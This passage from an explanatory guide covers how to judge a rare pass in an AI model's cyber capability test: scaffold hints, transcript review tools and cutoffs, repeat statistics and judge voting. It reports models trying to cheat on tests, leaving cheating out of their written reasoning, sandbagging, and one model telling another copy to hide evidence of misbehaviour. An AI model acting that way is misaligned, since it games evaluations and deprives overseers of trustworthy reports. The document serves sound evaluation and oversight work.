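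A reviewer who watches only for suspicious actions will miss help from the scaffold, because the model is just following its instructions. The help appears in the text that the scaffold sends to the model, so testers should search that text for the flag, the planted flaw and the file where the flag is stored. They can also put a much weaker model in the same scaffold. If a model that can barely use a command line passes too, the success probably came from the scaffold. The weak model might fail even with the scaffold's help, for instance if the scaffold supplies a correct method that takes skill to carry out. In that case, testers can remove the stored examples and run the original model again.

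A scaffold can contain general knowledge, such as a guide to common flaws in web applications, without invalidating the result, as long as the testers declare it. An attacker could write such a guide too. A page that names the target server's flaw would invalidate the result, because an attacker unfamiliar with the server could not write that page before finding the flaw.

### Hints, corrections and hand-picked outputs

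People help in ways that are harder to notice, often because they don't think of it as help. For example, a tester might restart a stuck attempt and type "maybe try the upload form", or fix a wrong address in the model's exploit because it is obviously a typo. In both cases the tester has shown the model which way to go or that it was nearly there.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Cybench, shows that a question can reveal information the model failed to find. Besides the full task, each challenge has subtasks, a series of questions that lead towards the flag. In their sample run of the MOTP challenge, GPT-4o failed to identify the file containing the flaw in the one-time password check. GPT-4o was then given the file's name and asked about a faulty operator in it. It answered correctly and went on to submit the correct flag. It got four of the five questions right, including the last, but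 it had been told which file contained the flaw.

Zhang and colleagues handle this properly by reporting guided and unguided results separately. The danger is in informal testing, where nobody plans or records the hints. Hints typed into the scaffold appear in the transcript, but if the tester edits a file on the attacking machine by hand, the transcript may show only that the file changed between two of the model's commands. Repeating the attempt without human intervention tests whether the success depended on either kind of help.

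Outside help is even harder to detect when it consists of choosing among the model's outputs. Suppose a model writes 50 laboratory protocols and an expert picks out the one that would work. The model wrote all of the chosen protocol, and the transcript shows no interference. The expert's contribution is visible only if the 49 unpublished protocols are too. A novice who can't make that choice hasn't got the important part from the model, which is knowing which protocol would work. Testers can expose this by keeping every output and asking the model, or someone without the expertise, to choose.

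The developer's cyber test is less vulnerable to this, because a program picked out attempt 50 by checking a flag.

The most thorough form of help is an expert who works with the model throughout, writing the prompts, dividing up the problem and abandoning bad ideas early. The expert may honestly report that the model "did everything", because the model typed every command. Such a success could be important evidence about what skilled attackers can do with the model, or it could show only that the expert is good at the job. To find out, testers need to know how well the expert does alone and how well a less skilled person does with the model.

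### Counting help in bits

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to quantify the help an agent needs. For tasks the agent couldn't finish alone, they proposed measuring "expert bits", the amount of information a human expert had to supply for it to succeed. Fewer bits mean the agent was closer to succeeding alone.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Picking one option out of $N$ equally likely ones takes

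$$b=\log_2 N$$

bits. If the web application in the example has 16 pages and the tester tells the model which one to attack, the hint is worth 4 bits. If an expert picks the best of eight suggested commands at each of ten steps, the help comes to 30 bits, enough to single out one path among about a billion. Handing over the flag itself, 32 random letters and digits, would take about 190 bits.

The number of bits of help a model needs can be used to estimate how often it would succeed without help. A model that lacks $b$ bits can sometimes guess them, and if it guesses evenly among the options, it gets them all right with probability $2^{-b}$. One chance in 50 corresponds to about 5.6 bits, so a model that needs a hint of that size to break in reliably should break in about once in 50 attempts without it. Under this simple picture, a rare unassisted success and a reliable success with a small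 hint indicate the same ability.

A count of expert bits doesn't measure how hard the information was to get. Telling the model which of 16 pages to attack counts as 4 bits, whether the tester guessed or spent a week studying the application. A short hint can also matter more than a long one, since telling the model that the flaw exists might take one bit and keep it from giving up. The count also depends on what the model would otherwise have done, because a hint towards a page it was about to attack anyway adds almost nothing. I would use expert bits to compare two models on the same task, and be wary of any absolute number.

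### Who gets the credit for an assisted success?

When a person and a model succeed together, even a perfect record of the help doesn't show whether the person would have succeeded without the model.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned each person to a group that could use language models or a group that had only the internet. In the language model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

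The participants were split almost evenly, so those percentages correspond to four people in the group with language models and five in the comparison group. If the researchers had run only the first group, they would have seen four novices complete a demanding series of laboratory procedures with a chatbot's help. Any one of them would have made an alarming case study, with a transcript full of good advice from the model. But a similar number of novices succeeded without the model, so nobody could say that it had made the difference in any particular case.

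A short formula makes the point exact. Let $p_1$ be the success rate with the model and $p_0$ the rate without it. If the model never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, the share of assisted successes that are due to the model is

$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

If 10% of attempts succeed with the model and 5% succeed without it, half of the assisted successes are due to the model. If the rates are equal, none are. This share can't be calculated from assisted attempts alone, however many there are or however closely one reads them, because they contain no information about $p_0$, the success rate without the model.

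The trial was too small to rule out that language models help novices. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rate runs from nine percentage points worse with the model to six points better, so the model could have doubled the rate without the trial detecting it. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would have required more than 400 people in each group. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

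The developer would face the same problem if the transcript of attempt 50 contained a typed hint. One assisted success wouldn't show whether the hint mattered. The developer could run many attempts with the hint and many without, which is easier with software than with people in a laboratory. But if the true success rates were 6% with the hint and 2% without, it would need nearly 400 attempts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To learn what the model adds to a human attacker, the developer would also have to let people attack the server without the model.

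## Examining the record of the attempt

The testers in the example have only a row in a results table. To find out how the model got the flag, they need to examine the record of attempt 50 in this order:

1. Save the transcript, the model version, both machines and the network logs.
2. Grade the saved submission again.
3. Trace the decisive information back to its source.
4. Compare the route with the intended solution.
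5. Record a verdict, with reasons.

Saving comes first because the scaffold builds fresh copies of both machines for every attempt and may delete the used ones within minutes. The trace comes before the comparison because a reviewer who starts from the official solution is likely to find every departure from it suspicious.

### Saving and regrading

The record needs to include more than the model's commands. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can classify reward hacking without the full instructions and constraints the agent received, and that the log should also include the grader's input, rubric and decision. The instructions can be hard to reconstruct because they come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the company that provides the model. If a rule against attacking neighbouring machines appears in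 only one of those places, a reviewer who hasn't seen it can't tell whether the model broke it.

For attempt 50, the developer should copy the disks of both machines, the target's logs, the network traffic and the grader's code. It should also record the exact model version and settings. A developer a few weeks from release may still be changing the model, so a later attempt could test a different version.

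Network logs can reveal activity that nobody was looking for in the transcript. AISI discovered an incident in its cyber tests when its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, an anonymity network, on 28 July 2026.

Grading a flag again takes seconds and catches only clerical faults, such as a pass recorded in the wrong row. If every attempt had its own flag, regrading would also catch a flag from an earlier attempt. Other tests take more work to check. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, gives its model judges recomputed scores and the agent's own account of its results. The judges also see which files the agent read and wrote, and each call it made to the evaluator.

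### Following the flag backwards

The quickest way to start the trace is to search the transcript for the first appearance of the flag. If the 32 characters first appear in the scaffold's instructions, the testers gave the answer away. If the model writes them before they appear anywhere else, it probably reproduced them from its training data. Otherwise, they first appear in the output of a command, and the reviewer can check why that command worked. A simple search can miss a flag that arrived encoded or in pieces, so the reviewer should also read backwards from the submission.

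Suppose the flag first appears in message 214, when the model opens the protected file. The model was able to open it because it had logged in as the administrator in message 209. It had found the password in message 201, in a backup script that any ordinary user of the machine could read. It had gained an ordinary user's access by exploiting a flaw that the testers had planted in the web application's upload form. The target's own logs show the same upload and login at the same times.

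The intended solution used a second weakness the testers had planted, a badly configured program that would have given the model administrator rights. The model never interacted with that program.

The verdict now depends on where the backup script came from. If the testers' installation software used the script to place the flag and then failed to delete the script, no real server would contain it, and the password was a solution leak. If the script was part of the server's nightly backup and the testers had overlooked the password in it, the model found a mistake that real administrators make. The files the testers used to build the server should show where the script came from.

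If they show that the script belonged to the backup, the reviewer can record a genuine success by an unplanned route, citing messages 201 to 214, the upload, the matching server logs and the build files. The reviewer should also state in the verdict that the attempt provides no evidence about the planted program.

Reviewers also need the option to record a case as unresolved. If the developer had lost the build files, a reviewer who had to choose between "genuine" and "false" would be guessing, and later readers would mistake the guess for a finding.

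### CAISI's review tool

One person can read a single transcript, but CAISI had too many to read by hand when it wanted to search its past tests for cheating, so it built a tool in which language models do the first reading. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how the tool works.

Each benchmark has its own rubric, with a category for each known way of cheating on it. Every category includes examples of what to count and what to leave out. The rubric also has an "other" category for new kinds of cheating and a separate flag for cheating that led directly to a successful solution. A reviewer model receives the rubric, the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution, which for Cybench consists of write-ups and working exploits.

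Three different models review each transcript. For every category that applies, each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. The tool combines the scores, and CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5. People confirmed every instance of successful cheating that CAISI reported, though CAISI warns that the tool may have missed others.

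CAISI developed the rubrics over several rounds. It began with deliberately oversensitive reviewer models, which might flag every internet search or every success that differed from the expected solution. People then read the flagged cases and removed the false alarms. Where the reviewer models disagreed, CAISI looked for an unclear rule and rewrote it.

Reviewer models made many false accusations on capture-the-flag challenges because designers hide flags in so many ways. A model that opens a settings file, finds a password and logs in may be following the designer's plan, as in the Cybench task that supplies login details in its files. Or it may have found a file that somebody forgot to delete. The commands are the same in both cases, so reviewers need the designer's solution to tell them apart. CAISI says its reviewers became significantly more reliable once they had that solution. They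 had also struggled to tell from the transcript whether an attempt had passed, so the tool supplies the score.

The password in the backup script was not part of the reference solution, so a reviewer who compared attempt 50 only with that solution might reasonably have flagged the pass. The build files were needed to determine whether the pass was genuine.

### Where the cutoff of 5 fits, and where it doesn't

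Averaging reduces the effect of one reviewer's mistake, but it can also cancel a correct warning from a single reviewer. If the three confidence scores are 10, 2 and 2, the average is 4.7 and the case falls below the cutoff. Gabor and colleagues used a more cautious rule in their fuller checks on programming problems, where they sent a case to a person if any of five model judges flagged it. That rule suits a lone dangerous pass better, because there is only one transcript to read.

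A confidence of 5 may also mean different things to different reviewers. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that judges use different parts of a 0-to-10 scale, so it sets a separate cutoff for each judge in each test environment such that the judge flags 5% of honest examples.

When cheating is rare, even a judge with a 5% false-alarm rate will mostly flag attempts that involved no cheating. If three of 1,000 transcripts contained successful cheating, roughly the rate CAISI found on Cybench, the judge would wrongly flag about 50 others. Even if it also caught all three real cases, about 94% of its flags would be wrong. Human confirmation is therefore essential to CAISI's figures.

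Reviewer models also make mistakes that a human reader probably wouldn't. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, reports that reviewers sometimes start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it. They also report things that aren't in the transcript, so the guide recommends making them cite the relevant passage. Some favour outputs from models similar to themselves. The developer in the example should therefore include reviewer models from other companies, since its own might grade a similar model too leniently.

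Long transcripts are also difficult to check. In an earlier case study of its cyber tests, UK AISI got more reliable results when a model scanned one message at a time than when it read the whole transcript. But if attempt 50 had a problem, it was in how a script, a password and a login were connected, and a scanner that saw each message alone could find all three harmless.

### Attempted cheating in AISI's cyber tests

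On 21 July 2026, AISI published its study of cheating in tests where models must find a hidden flag. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden, and the model takes it to reach the goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't allow. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone, though CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating* calls the behaviour deception.

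AISI's definition treats a failed attack on the grading system as cheating. CAISI's does not, because Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as solving a task in a way that undermines the measurement. This difference affects how many cases each definition counts.

AISI used a language model to monitor each run, including the tested model's reasoning and actions. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by testing it on cases that people had found. Because the monitor may still have missed some cases, AISI describes its results as lower bounds on the amount of cheating.

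The rates appear in a chart in AISI's study, and two news reports give them as numbers. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, in The Next Web, reports 475 runs for each of the five models. *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, in The Decoder, gives the same rates and a count of 67 runs for GPT-5.4. The other counts below were calculated from these rates.

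| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat | Approximate count out of 475 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

Across all five models, that comes to about 261 of 2,375 runs, or 11%. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and thinks the way developers train a model matters a great deal.

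None of these figures measures how often cheating succeeds. AISI says it knows of no successful cheating in its published results, for which people review the transcripts, but it would not know about any cheating that the reviewers missed.

At a rate of 11%, the developer should expect the model to try to cheat in five or six of its 50 attempts. Finding cheating in attempt 50 would therefore be unsurprising, and it wouldn't show that the pass was false. The model might have searched the web for a write-up, found nothing, and gone on to break in properly. To reject the pass, the reviewer has to show that the success depended on something the cheating supplied. If message 90 contains a failed attack on the grader but the flag came from the backup script, the attack belongs in a report on the model's behaviour and doesn't affect whether the pass is genuine.

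Kirgis and colleagues recommend first checking whether a behaviour occurs mainly in successful or failed attempts. If nearly all the reward hacking is in failed attempts, it does little to inflate the score. The same comparison can reveal a bad rubric, such as one that is meant to find causes of failure but flags more successes than failures.

### Asking the model, or reading its reasoning

When AISI asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that a model may have misunderstood the rules. Its answer would then be sincere but still useless for deciding whether the pass is valid.

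An admission of cheating is helpful because the reviewer can look up the action and check it, but a denial is much less useful. Suppose the testers think there is a 20% chance that a pass came from cheating, that a model which cheated admits it half the time, and that an honest model never says it cheated. A denial then lowers the chance of cheating only from 20% to about 11%. If models that cheat always deny it, a denial doesn't lower the chance at all.

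Written reasoning has a different weakness in that much of it may be missing. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes before each action, and The Decoder reports that the model wrote none in 87% of the cases of cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more, but in 40% of its cheating cases the reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

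A model can also discuss the rules in its reasoning and then break them. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol considered whether using a particular control interface would break the rules, then took a different forbidden action. A reviewer who read only the first part might have concluded that the model was careful.

Commands, tool outputs and server logs are better evidence than the model's own account because they record what happened whether or not the model described it. For the same reason, they need to be kept out of the model's reach. METR (2026), reporting on its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, gives further reason to protect them, mentioning that incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

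### Throwing away a real success

A reviewer can wrongly discard a genuine success, and badly written rules make this more likely. CAISI used to tell models on CVE-Bench that they could use only the information provided. A strict reading would disqualify a model that downloaded the target's source code to look for the flaw, which human vulnerability researchers often do. CAISI now allows models to download the source code but still forbids them to look up exploits or analyses of the flaw. It says clearer rules also reduced false accusations from its review tool.

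Hamin and Edelman argue that the evaluator's intent decides whether a success is valid, regardless of what the model understood or whether it broke an explicit rule. This works well when the evaluator has written the intent down. In the example, the testers didn't, so they could say they meant to test either whether the model could break into a badly maintained server or whether it could exploit the program they had planted. Attempt 50 passes the first test and fails the second, so a developer that chooses between them after reading the transcript can get either verdict.

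Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators need to know whether an agent would still succeed after a small change to the scaffold or the environment, because a benchmark is meant to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. They are responding to the objection that "a win is a win", which holds that a success should count however the model achieved it, since finding an unforeseen shortcut shows some ability.

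The objection is stronger for dangerous abilities than for ordinary ones, because an attacker can use any method that works, whereas a customer may care how a program repairs a bug. The objection still fails when the shortcut exists only inside the test, such as a password left behind by the testers' installation software.

Graders also reject good work when no reviewer is involved. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline tasks in τ-Bench, the customer service benchmark whose grader accepted empty replies, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. When they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the benchmark had understated the agents' ability by about half. Some of that rise came from their method, because they had started by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed,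 and removing 25 tasks with almost no successes from a set of 50 will roughly double any score. The flaws were real, but the higher figure doesn't show how the agents would have done on corrected versions of those 25 tasks.

### Why checking only the passes skews the count

If testers examine only the passes, every correction they make lowers the score. For example, if only attempt 50 of 50 passed, reviewing it could change the result from one success to none, but testers would miss any success wrongly marked as a failure among the other 49.

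Reviewing only the passes can leave the total further from the truth than no review at all. For example, 1,000 attempts across a suite of tests might include 20 genuine successes. The grader passes 16 of these and, because of bugs, fails the other four. It also passes eight attempts that were not genuine, which brings the total to 24, four too high. Reviewers then examine the 24 passes. They correctly remove the eight false ones but also throw out two genuine successes because the routes looked strange, which leaves 14, six too low.

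A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to discount a single pass. It can keep searching the transcript until it finds something irregular, without having to invent evidence. If honest successes contain attempts to cheat about as often as other runs, one in nine will contain something that looks damning out of context. Nobody looks as hard at a failure, since it already supports the release. An organisation that campaigns about the dangers of AI could have the opposite bias and accept a pass too easily.

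An outside evaluator reduces the developer's influence but doesn't entirely remove it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR understood this approval as a check for confidential material and says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

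### Rules fixed in advance

METR's tests of the same model show how much can depend on the rule for invalid passes. METR measures a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold, and the estimate changed enormously with the treatment of those attempts:

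| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. But it had a standard rule before it saw the data, and it published the alternatives, so readers can see that the choice of rule accounts for most of the difference. A developer that picked its rule after seeing the data could have reported almost any result it wanted.

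Counting an invalid pass as a failure records a failure that nobody observed. A model that copies the answer in its first ten minutes might have solved the task without it. If attempt 50 had turned out to rest on a leak, the most accurate summary would be 49 failures and one attempt that provided no evidence either way, rather than 0 out of 50. However, discarding attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

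Kirgis and colleagues point out that even careful evaluators fail to foresee every shortcut, so rules written in advance can't cover everything. The developer in the example had no rule about backup scripts, but it could still have written down the claim it was testing, which machines were in bounds and what kinds of help would invalidate a pass. When a new kind of case forces testers to add a rule, they should date the change, explain it and apply the new rule to every earlier attempt. They should be suspicious of a rule that disqualifies only the one unwelcome pass.

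### Blinded reviewers and the other 49 attempts

Dubois and colleagues advise that human raters shouldn't know what the automatic reviewer decided or what result the researchers expect. Blinding is difficult when the transcript ends with a correct flag. The developer could cut off the transcript of attempt 50 just before the model opens the protected file, mix it with transcripts of failed attempts cut off at similar points, and ask an outside reviewer which attempts had gained administrator rights and how. The reviewer needn't know the model's name or the release date.

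A blinded reviewer, however, may lack information that would prevent mistakes. CAISI's reviewers did better when they knew the score. Kirgis and colleagues instead withheld the grader's result on τ-Bench. They gave model judges the agent's submission and the reference answer, and asked whether the submission should count as correct. The developer can get some of the benefits of both approaches by having a reviewer write one judgement blind and a second after seeing the full record. If the two differ, both should stay on file.

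It can also test the reviewers by giving them one transcript in which a human expert really broke into the server and another in which the flag came from a leftover file. A reviewer who rejects the first or accepts the second shouldn't make the final decision on whether attempt 50 was genuine.

Reviewing failures can correct the bias from examining only passes, but a small sample may not help much. If one of the 49 failures was actually a success, a reviewer who reads ten at random has only a 20% chance of picking it. Searching all 49 for the flag takes far less work. If the string appears in a command's output but the model never submitted it, perhaps because its budget ran out, the model may have broken in without getting credit. Searching the target's logs for administrator logins would catch attempts that got almost as far.

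Reading the records of failed attempts can also change how many attempts count toward the pass rate. UK AISI's case study covered 6,390 attempts on cyber tasks by nine models released up to May 2025. One model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, mostly by submitting apologies through the tool meant for flags. From the pass rate alone, these refusals would have looked like a lack of skill.

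The failures also help in judging whether a pass is unusual. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking closely at successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found a shortcut. But in UK AISI's study, transcripts with fewer than 100 messages tended to be successes, because an attempt ends when the model submits the right flag, while a failing model keeps going until it runs out of budget. If a pass took 214 messages and the failures took 800, that difference alone would be no reason to doubt the pass.

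## Repeating the success under changed conditions

Suppose the developer in the example has lost the build files. Nobody can tell whether the backup script belonged to the server or the testers' installation software left it there, and another reading of the transcript won't settle that. The developer can still try to repeat the success, in four ways:

1. Grade the saved submission again.
2. Run new attempts at the same task in the same set-up.
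3. Change the task or seal off part of the environment, then run new attempts.
4. Have another team run the test.

Each can expose some causes of a false pass and miss others:

| Cause | Grade again | Same task again | Changed task or sealed environment | Another team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in the record | Yes | No | No | No |
| Grader error | With a different grader | Rarely | If the change removes the fault | If it writes its own grader |
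| Grader exploitation | With a different grader | Rarely | If the model can't fool the new grader | If it writes its own grader |
| Memorised solution | No | No | If the remembered steps stop working | If it builds a new target |
| Solution leak | No | Rarely | If the seal covers the source | If it rebuilds the environment |
| Human help | No | If nobody helps this time | If nobody helps this time | If nobody passes on hints |
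| Luck | No | With enough attempts | With enough attempts | With enough attempts |

Running the same task again is a poor test for most of these causes, because the scaffold builds both machines from the same files every time. If the testers' software left the script behind on attempt 50, it will leave it behind on attempt 51. A second success through the same password would add no evidence on the disputed point. A fault can even make a pass easier to repeat, because copying an answer from a fixed place usually takes fewer steps than breaking into a server.

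### What a failed repeat means

Suppose the developer runs ten more attempts and they all fail. If the model's true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{10}$. For a model that really succeeds one time in ten, that comes to 35%, so ten failures are quite an ordinary result. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one more success, the developer needs

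$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts, rounded up. For low rates this is roughly three divided by the rate.

| True success rate | Chance that ten more attempts all fail | Attempts for a 95% chance of another success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 2% | 82% | 149 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

The same failures can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often the developer expected a genuine ability to produce a success. Suppose the developer starts with even odds that attempt 50 was a genuine success or a freak event that will never recur. If a genuine ability would succeed 10% of the time, ten failures lower the chance that attempt 50 was genuine from 50% to about 26%. If it would succeed 2% of the time, ten failures lower that chance only to about 45%, and it would take 146 failures to lower it to 5%.

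If a developer expects a success rate of around 2% and plans only ten repeats, the check will probably come out negative whether or not the original success was genuine. The developer should first work out how many attempts it needs, and if it can't run that many, it shouldn't describe a negative result as a failure to reproduce.

Repeats also give a fairer estimate of how often the model succeeds. If the developer chose this task from a large suite because the model unexpectedly passed it, including that pass would bias the estimate, so only the new attempts should count.

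### When the model has changed, or isn't trying

A long run of failures might also mean that the developer is no longer testing the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that later iterations of one model can meaningfully change estimates of what the most advanced systems can do. AISI was describing an improvement, but a model could also perform worse on the repeats if the developer has spent the two weeks since the success training it to refuse attacks.

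As a control, the developer can pick an easier task that the model used to pass nine times out of ten and run it ten times alongside the repeats. If the model now fails most of those runs too, something has changed in the model or the set-up, and the developer can learn little about attempt 50 from the failures on the server.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to rule out. Attempt 50 was also a test, so anyone who suspects sandbagging has to explain why the model succeeded then but not now. The retest may look more like a test than the original did, or the developer may have trained the model further in the meantime. One partial check is to give the model the exploit from attempt 50 and ask it only to run it. If the model fails to run a working exploit that it wrote itself, it probably hasn't lost the skill. It may be refusing or sandbagging, and an open refusal, at least,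 should appear in the transcript.

### Changing the task when successes are rare

To find out whether attempt 50 depended on the backup script, the developer could delete the script and run another 50 attempts. It would learn almost nothing if they all failed, because a model with a 2% success rate fails 50 times in a row 36% of the time even when deleting the script makes no difference.

Starting from the middle takes less compute. The testers can restore both machines and the conversation to message 200, just before the model found the password, if the scaffold took snapshots or if they can replay the recorded commands. They then delete the script and let the model continue.

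Suppose that the model gets onto the server as an ordinary user in 10% of attempts, and gains administrator rights in 20% of those, so 2% of attempts succeed overall. For a 95% chance of another success, the developer would need 149 attempts from the start but only 14 from the snapshot. Testing the first half separately would take another 29 attempts, for a total of 43.

The restored conversation contains everything the model had worked out by message 200, so a success from there shows only that the model can finish an attack that has begun well. If attempt 50 had reached an unusually good position by then, the 20% would be too high for the model's other attempts.

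When successes are rare, each extra version of the task requires another long series of attempts, so the developer could start with the strictest version rather than change one thing at a time. That version would have a new flag, no outside internet access, no script, and a rebuilt server with the same kind of flaw on a different page. One success there would count against several explanations for a false success at once. The developer would need to undo the changes one by one only if the model kept failing, and those failures may just mean that the changes made the task harder.

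### Asking the same grader again

Regrading takes little time and compute, so testers may want to do it many times. This is pointless when the grader is a program that compares two strings, because the result will be the same. A model judge may give different answers to the same question, so testers might run it nine times and take the majority answer. That works well if the judge's mistakes are independent. But if the judge tends to misgrade a particular submission every time, a majority vote can make the wrong result more likely than a single grading would.

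*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a worked example with 1,000 submissions, of which 400 are correct. The judge always accepts 360 of the correct ones and always rejects the other 40. Of the 600 wrong submissions, 360 are plausible enough that the judge accepts them on 75% of calls. It accepts the remaining 240 on only 5%.

With one call per submission, the judge accepts 360 correct submissions and, on average, 282 wrong ones (270 plausible and 12 implausible). The share of accepted submissions that are correct is 360 out of 642, or 0.561. Taking the majority over a very large number of calls removes the 12 implausible ones. But the judge accepts each plausible wrong submission on most calls, so the majority vote accepts all 360 of them, and the correct share falls to 360 out of 720, or 0.500.

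Most of the damage has occurred by nine calls, when the majority accepts about 342 wrong submissions and the share has fallen to about 0.51.

More calls don't always hurt, even when they let through more wrong submissions. Let $T_k$ be the share of correct submissions that a majority of $k$ calls accepts, and $F_k$ the share of wrong ones. Going from one call to $k$ calls lowers the share of accepted submissions that are correct exactly when

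$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

In the example, the left side rises to about 1.28 while the right side stays at 1. Iyengar also gives a case with the opposite result, in which the judge accepts each correct submission on 60% of calls. A majority vote over many calls then accepts all of them, and the share rises from 0.460 to 0.526.

Iyengar used published verdicts from eight AI judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, and found that extra judge calls helped more on one benchmark than on another. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. Going from one call to nine, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. The share of accepted answers that were correct, averaged over the problems, hardly changed. On GPQA,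 a set of graduate-level science questions, the same increase in calls raised that average share from 56.9% to 63.8%.

The developer can't know whether more judges will help until it has tested them on submissions it already knows to be right or wrong. Eight judges who read the same persuasive laboratory protocol may share the same gap in knowledge. For a cyber attack, running the exploit is usually better than having judges vote.

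In the same paper's comparison of 17 models on short programming tasks, the standard tests wrongly passed 1.5% of the faulty programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models' mistakes were harder for the tests to catch. When testers repeat a test on a newer model, the false-pass rate they measured on an older one is probably too low.

### Rechecking 84 recorded passes

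In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026), Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues propose combining regrading with repeated runs. They leave a benchmark's recorded score unchanged and add four checks. The first runs the benchmark's own grader on the saved output. The second traces the answer back to a computation or a source, and the third compares the agent's final claim with the regraded result. The fourth runs the task five more times to see whether the scores stay in one band (pass, partial credit or fail).

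They tried this on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, with agents built on five models. The benchmark had recorded 84 passes on the 50 tasks that they repeated for all five models.

| Checks applied | Passes left |
|---|---|
| None | 84 |
| Regrading | 50 |
| Regrading and five repeats | 34 |
| All four | 19 |

That leaves 23%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 33%. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 recorded passes cleared all four checks.

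The other 65 passes on the first benchmark were not necessarily false. Of the 34 that dropped out at the regrading stage, ten came from tasks whose graders couldn't run offline, and one more couldn't be verified. The grader had originally passed the remaining 23 but failed them on regrading. These are more worrying, but also a little odd, because when Sediqin and colleagues ran the graders five times on the same saved output, they got the same verdict every time on all 108 tasks in the wider study. If a grader is that consistent, a changed verdict may mean that something differed between the two gradings, such as a missing file or a different software version, and either score could be the wrong one.

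The most useful result for attempt 50 comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of its passes survived both regrading and the five repeats, but seven of those then failed one of the other two checks, mostly because the agent had produced the right value without any visible computation. Its results were largely unearned even though its scores were the most stable of the five models, moving between bands on 18% of tasks.

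In one medical task, the agent was supposed to compute a value, but its instructions happened to state it, and the agent copied it. Three of the five repeats also got full marks. Tracing can miss cases too. When Sediqin and colleagues planted reference answers in clean runs, their check caught 36 of the 38 that had no source, but only 2 of the 45 that a program had written.

The rule for repeats doesn't suit dangerous capability tests because it checks whether the five repeats agree with one another, but not whether they agree with the recorded score. One pass by a Gemini agent originally earned full marks, then scored zero on all five repeats. It still counts among the 19 trusted passes because the five zeros agree. Sediqin and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that requiring the repeats to match the recorded band would leave 18 trusted passes.

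The rule gives almost perverse results for a rare success. If the model breaks into the server 2% of the time, five repeats will all fail about 90% of the time. When they do, their scores agree and attempt 50 passes the check. If one of the five succeeds, the scores disagree and attempt 50 fails the check, so the second success the developer was looking for counts against the first.

The proposal is about whether a score reflects the agent's normal performance. Sediqin and colleagues describe a pass that holds one time in five as "luck recorded as competence". That is reasonable for somebody choosing an agent to do their accounts. But one in five is good enough for an attacker who can retry freely, so a safety tester should report how many of the repeats succeeded and avoid the word "stable".

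Two of Sediqin and colleagues' practices are worth copying. Before counting a repeat, they discard runs that failed for technical reasons, such as exhausted credit or a dead test machine. They also report that two series of repeats on Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed. In the first, 25% of 87 tasks changed band. In the second, which used the same configuration and 50 of those tasks, 46% did, which is 23 tasks rather than the roughly 13 expected from the first series. Five repeats therefore give only a rough estimate of a task's stability, and another five may give a different result.

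### Claude Mythos Preview's network attack

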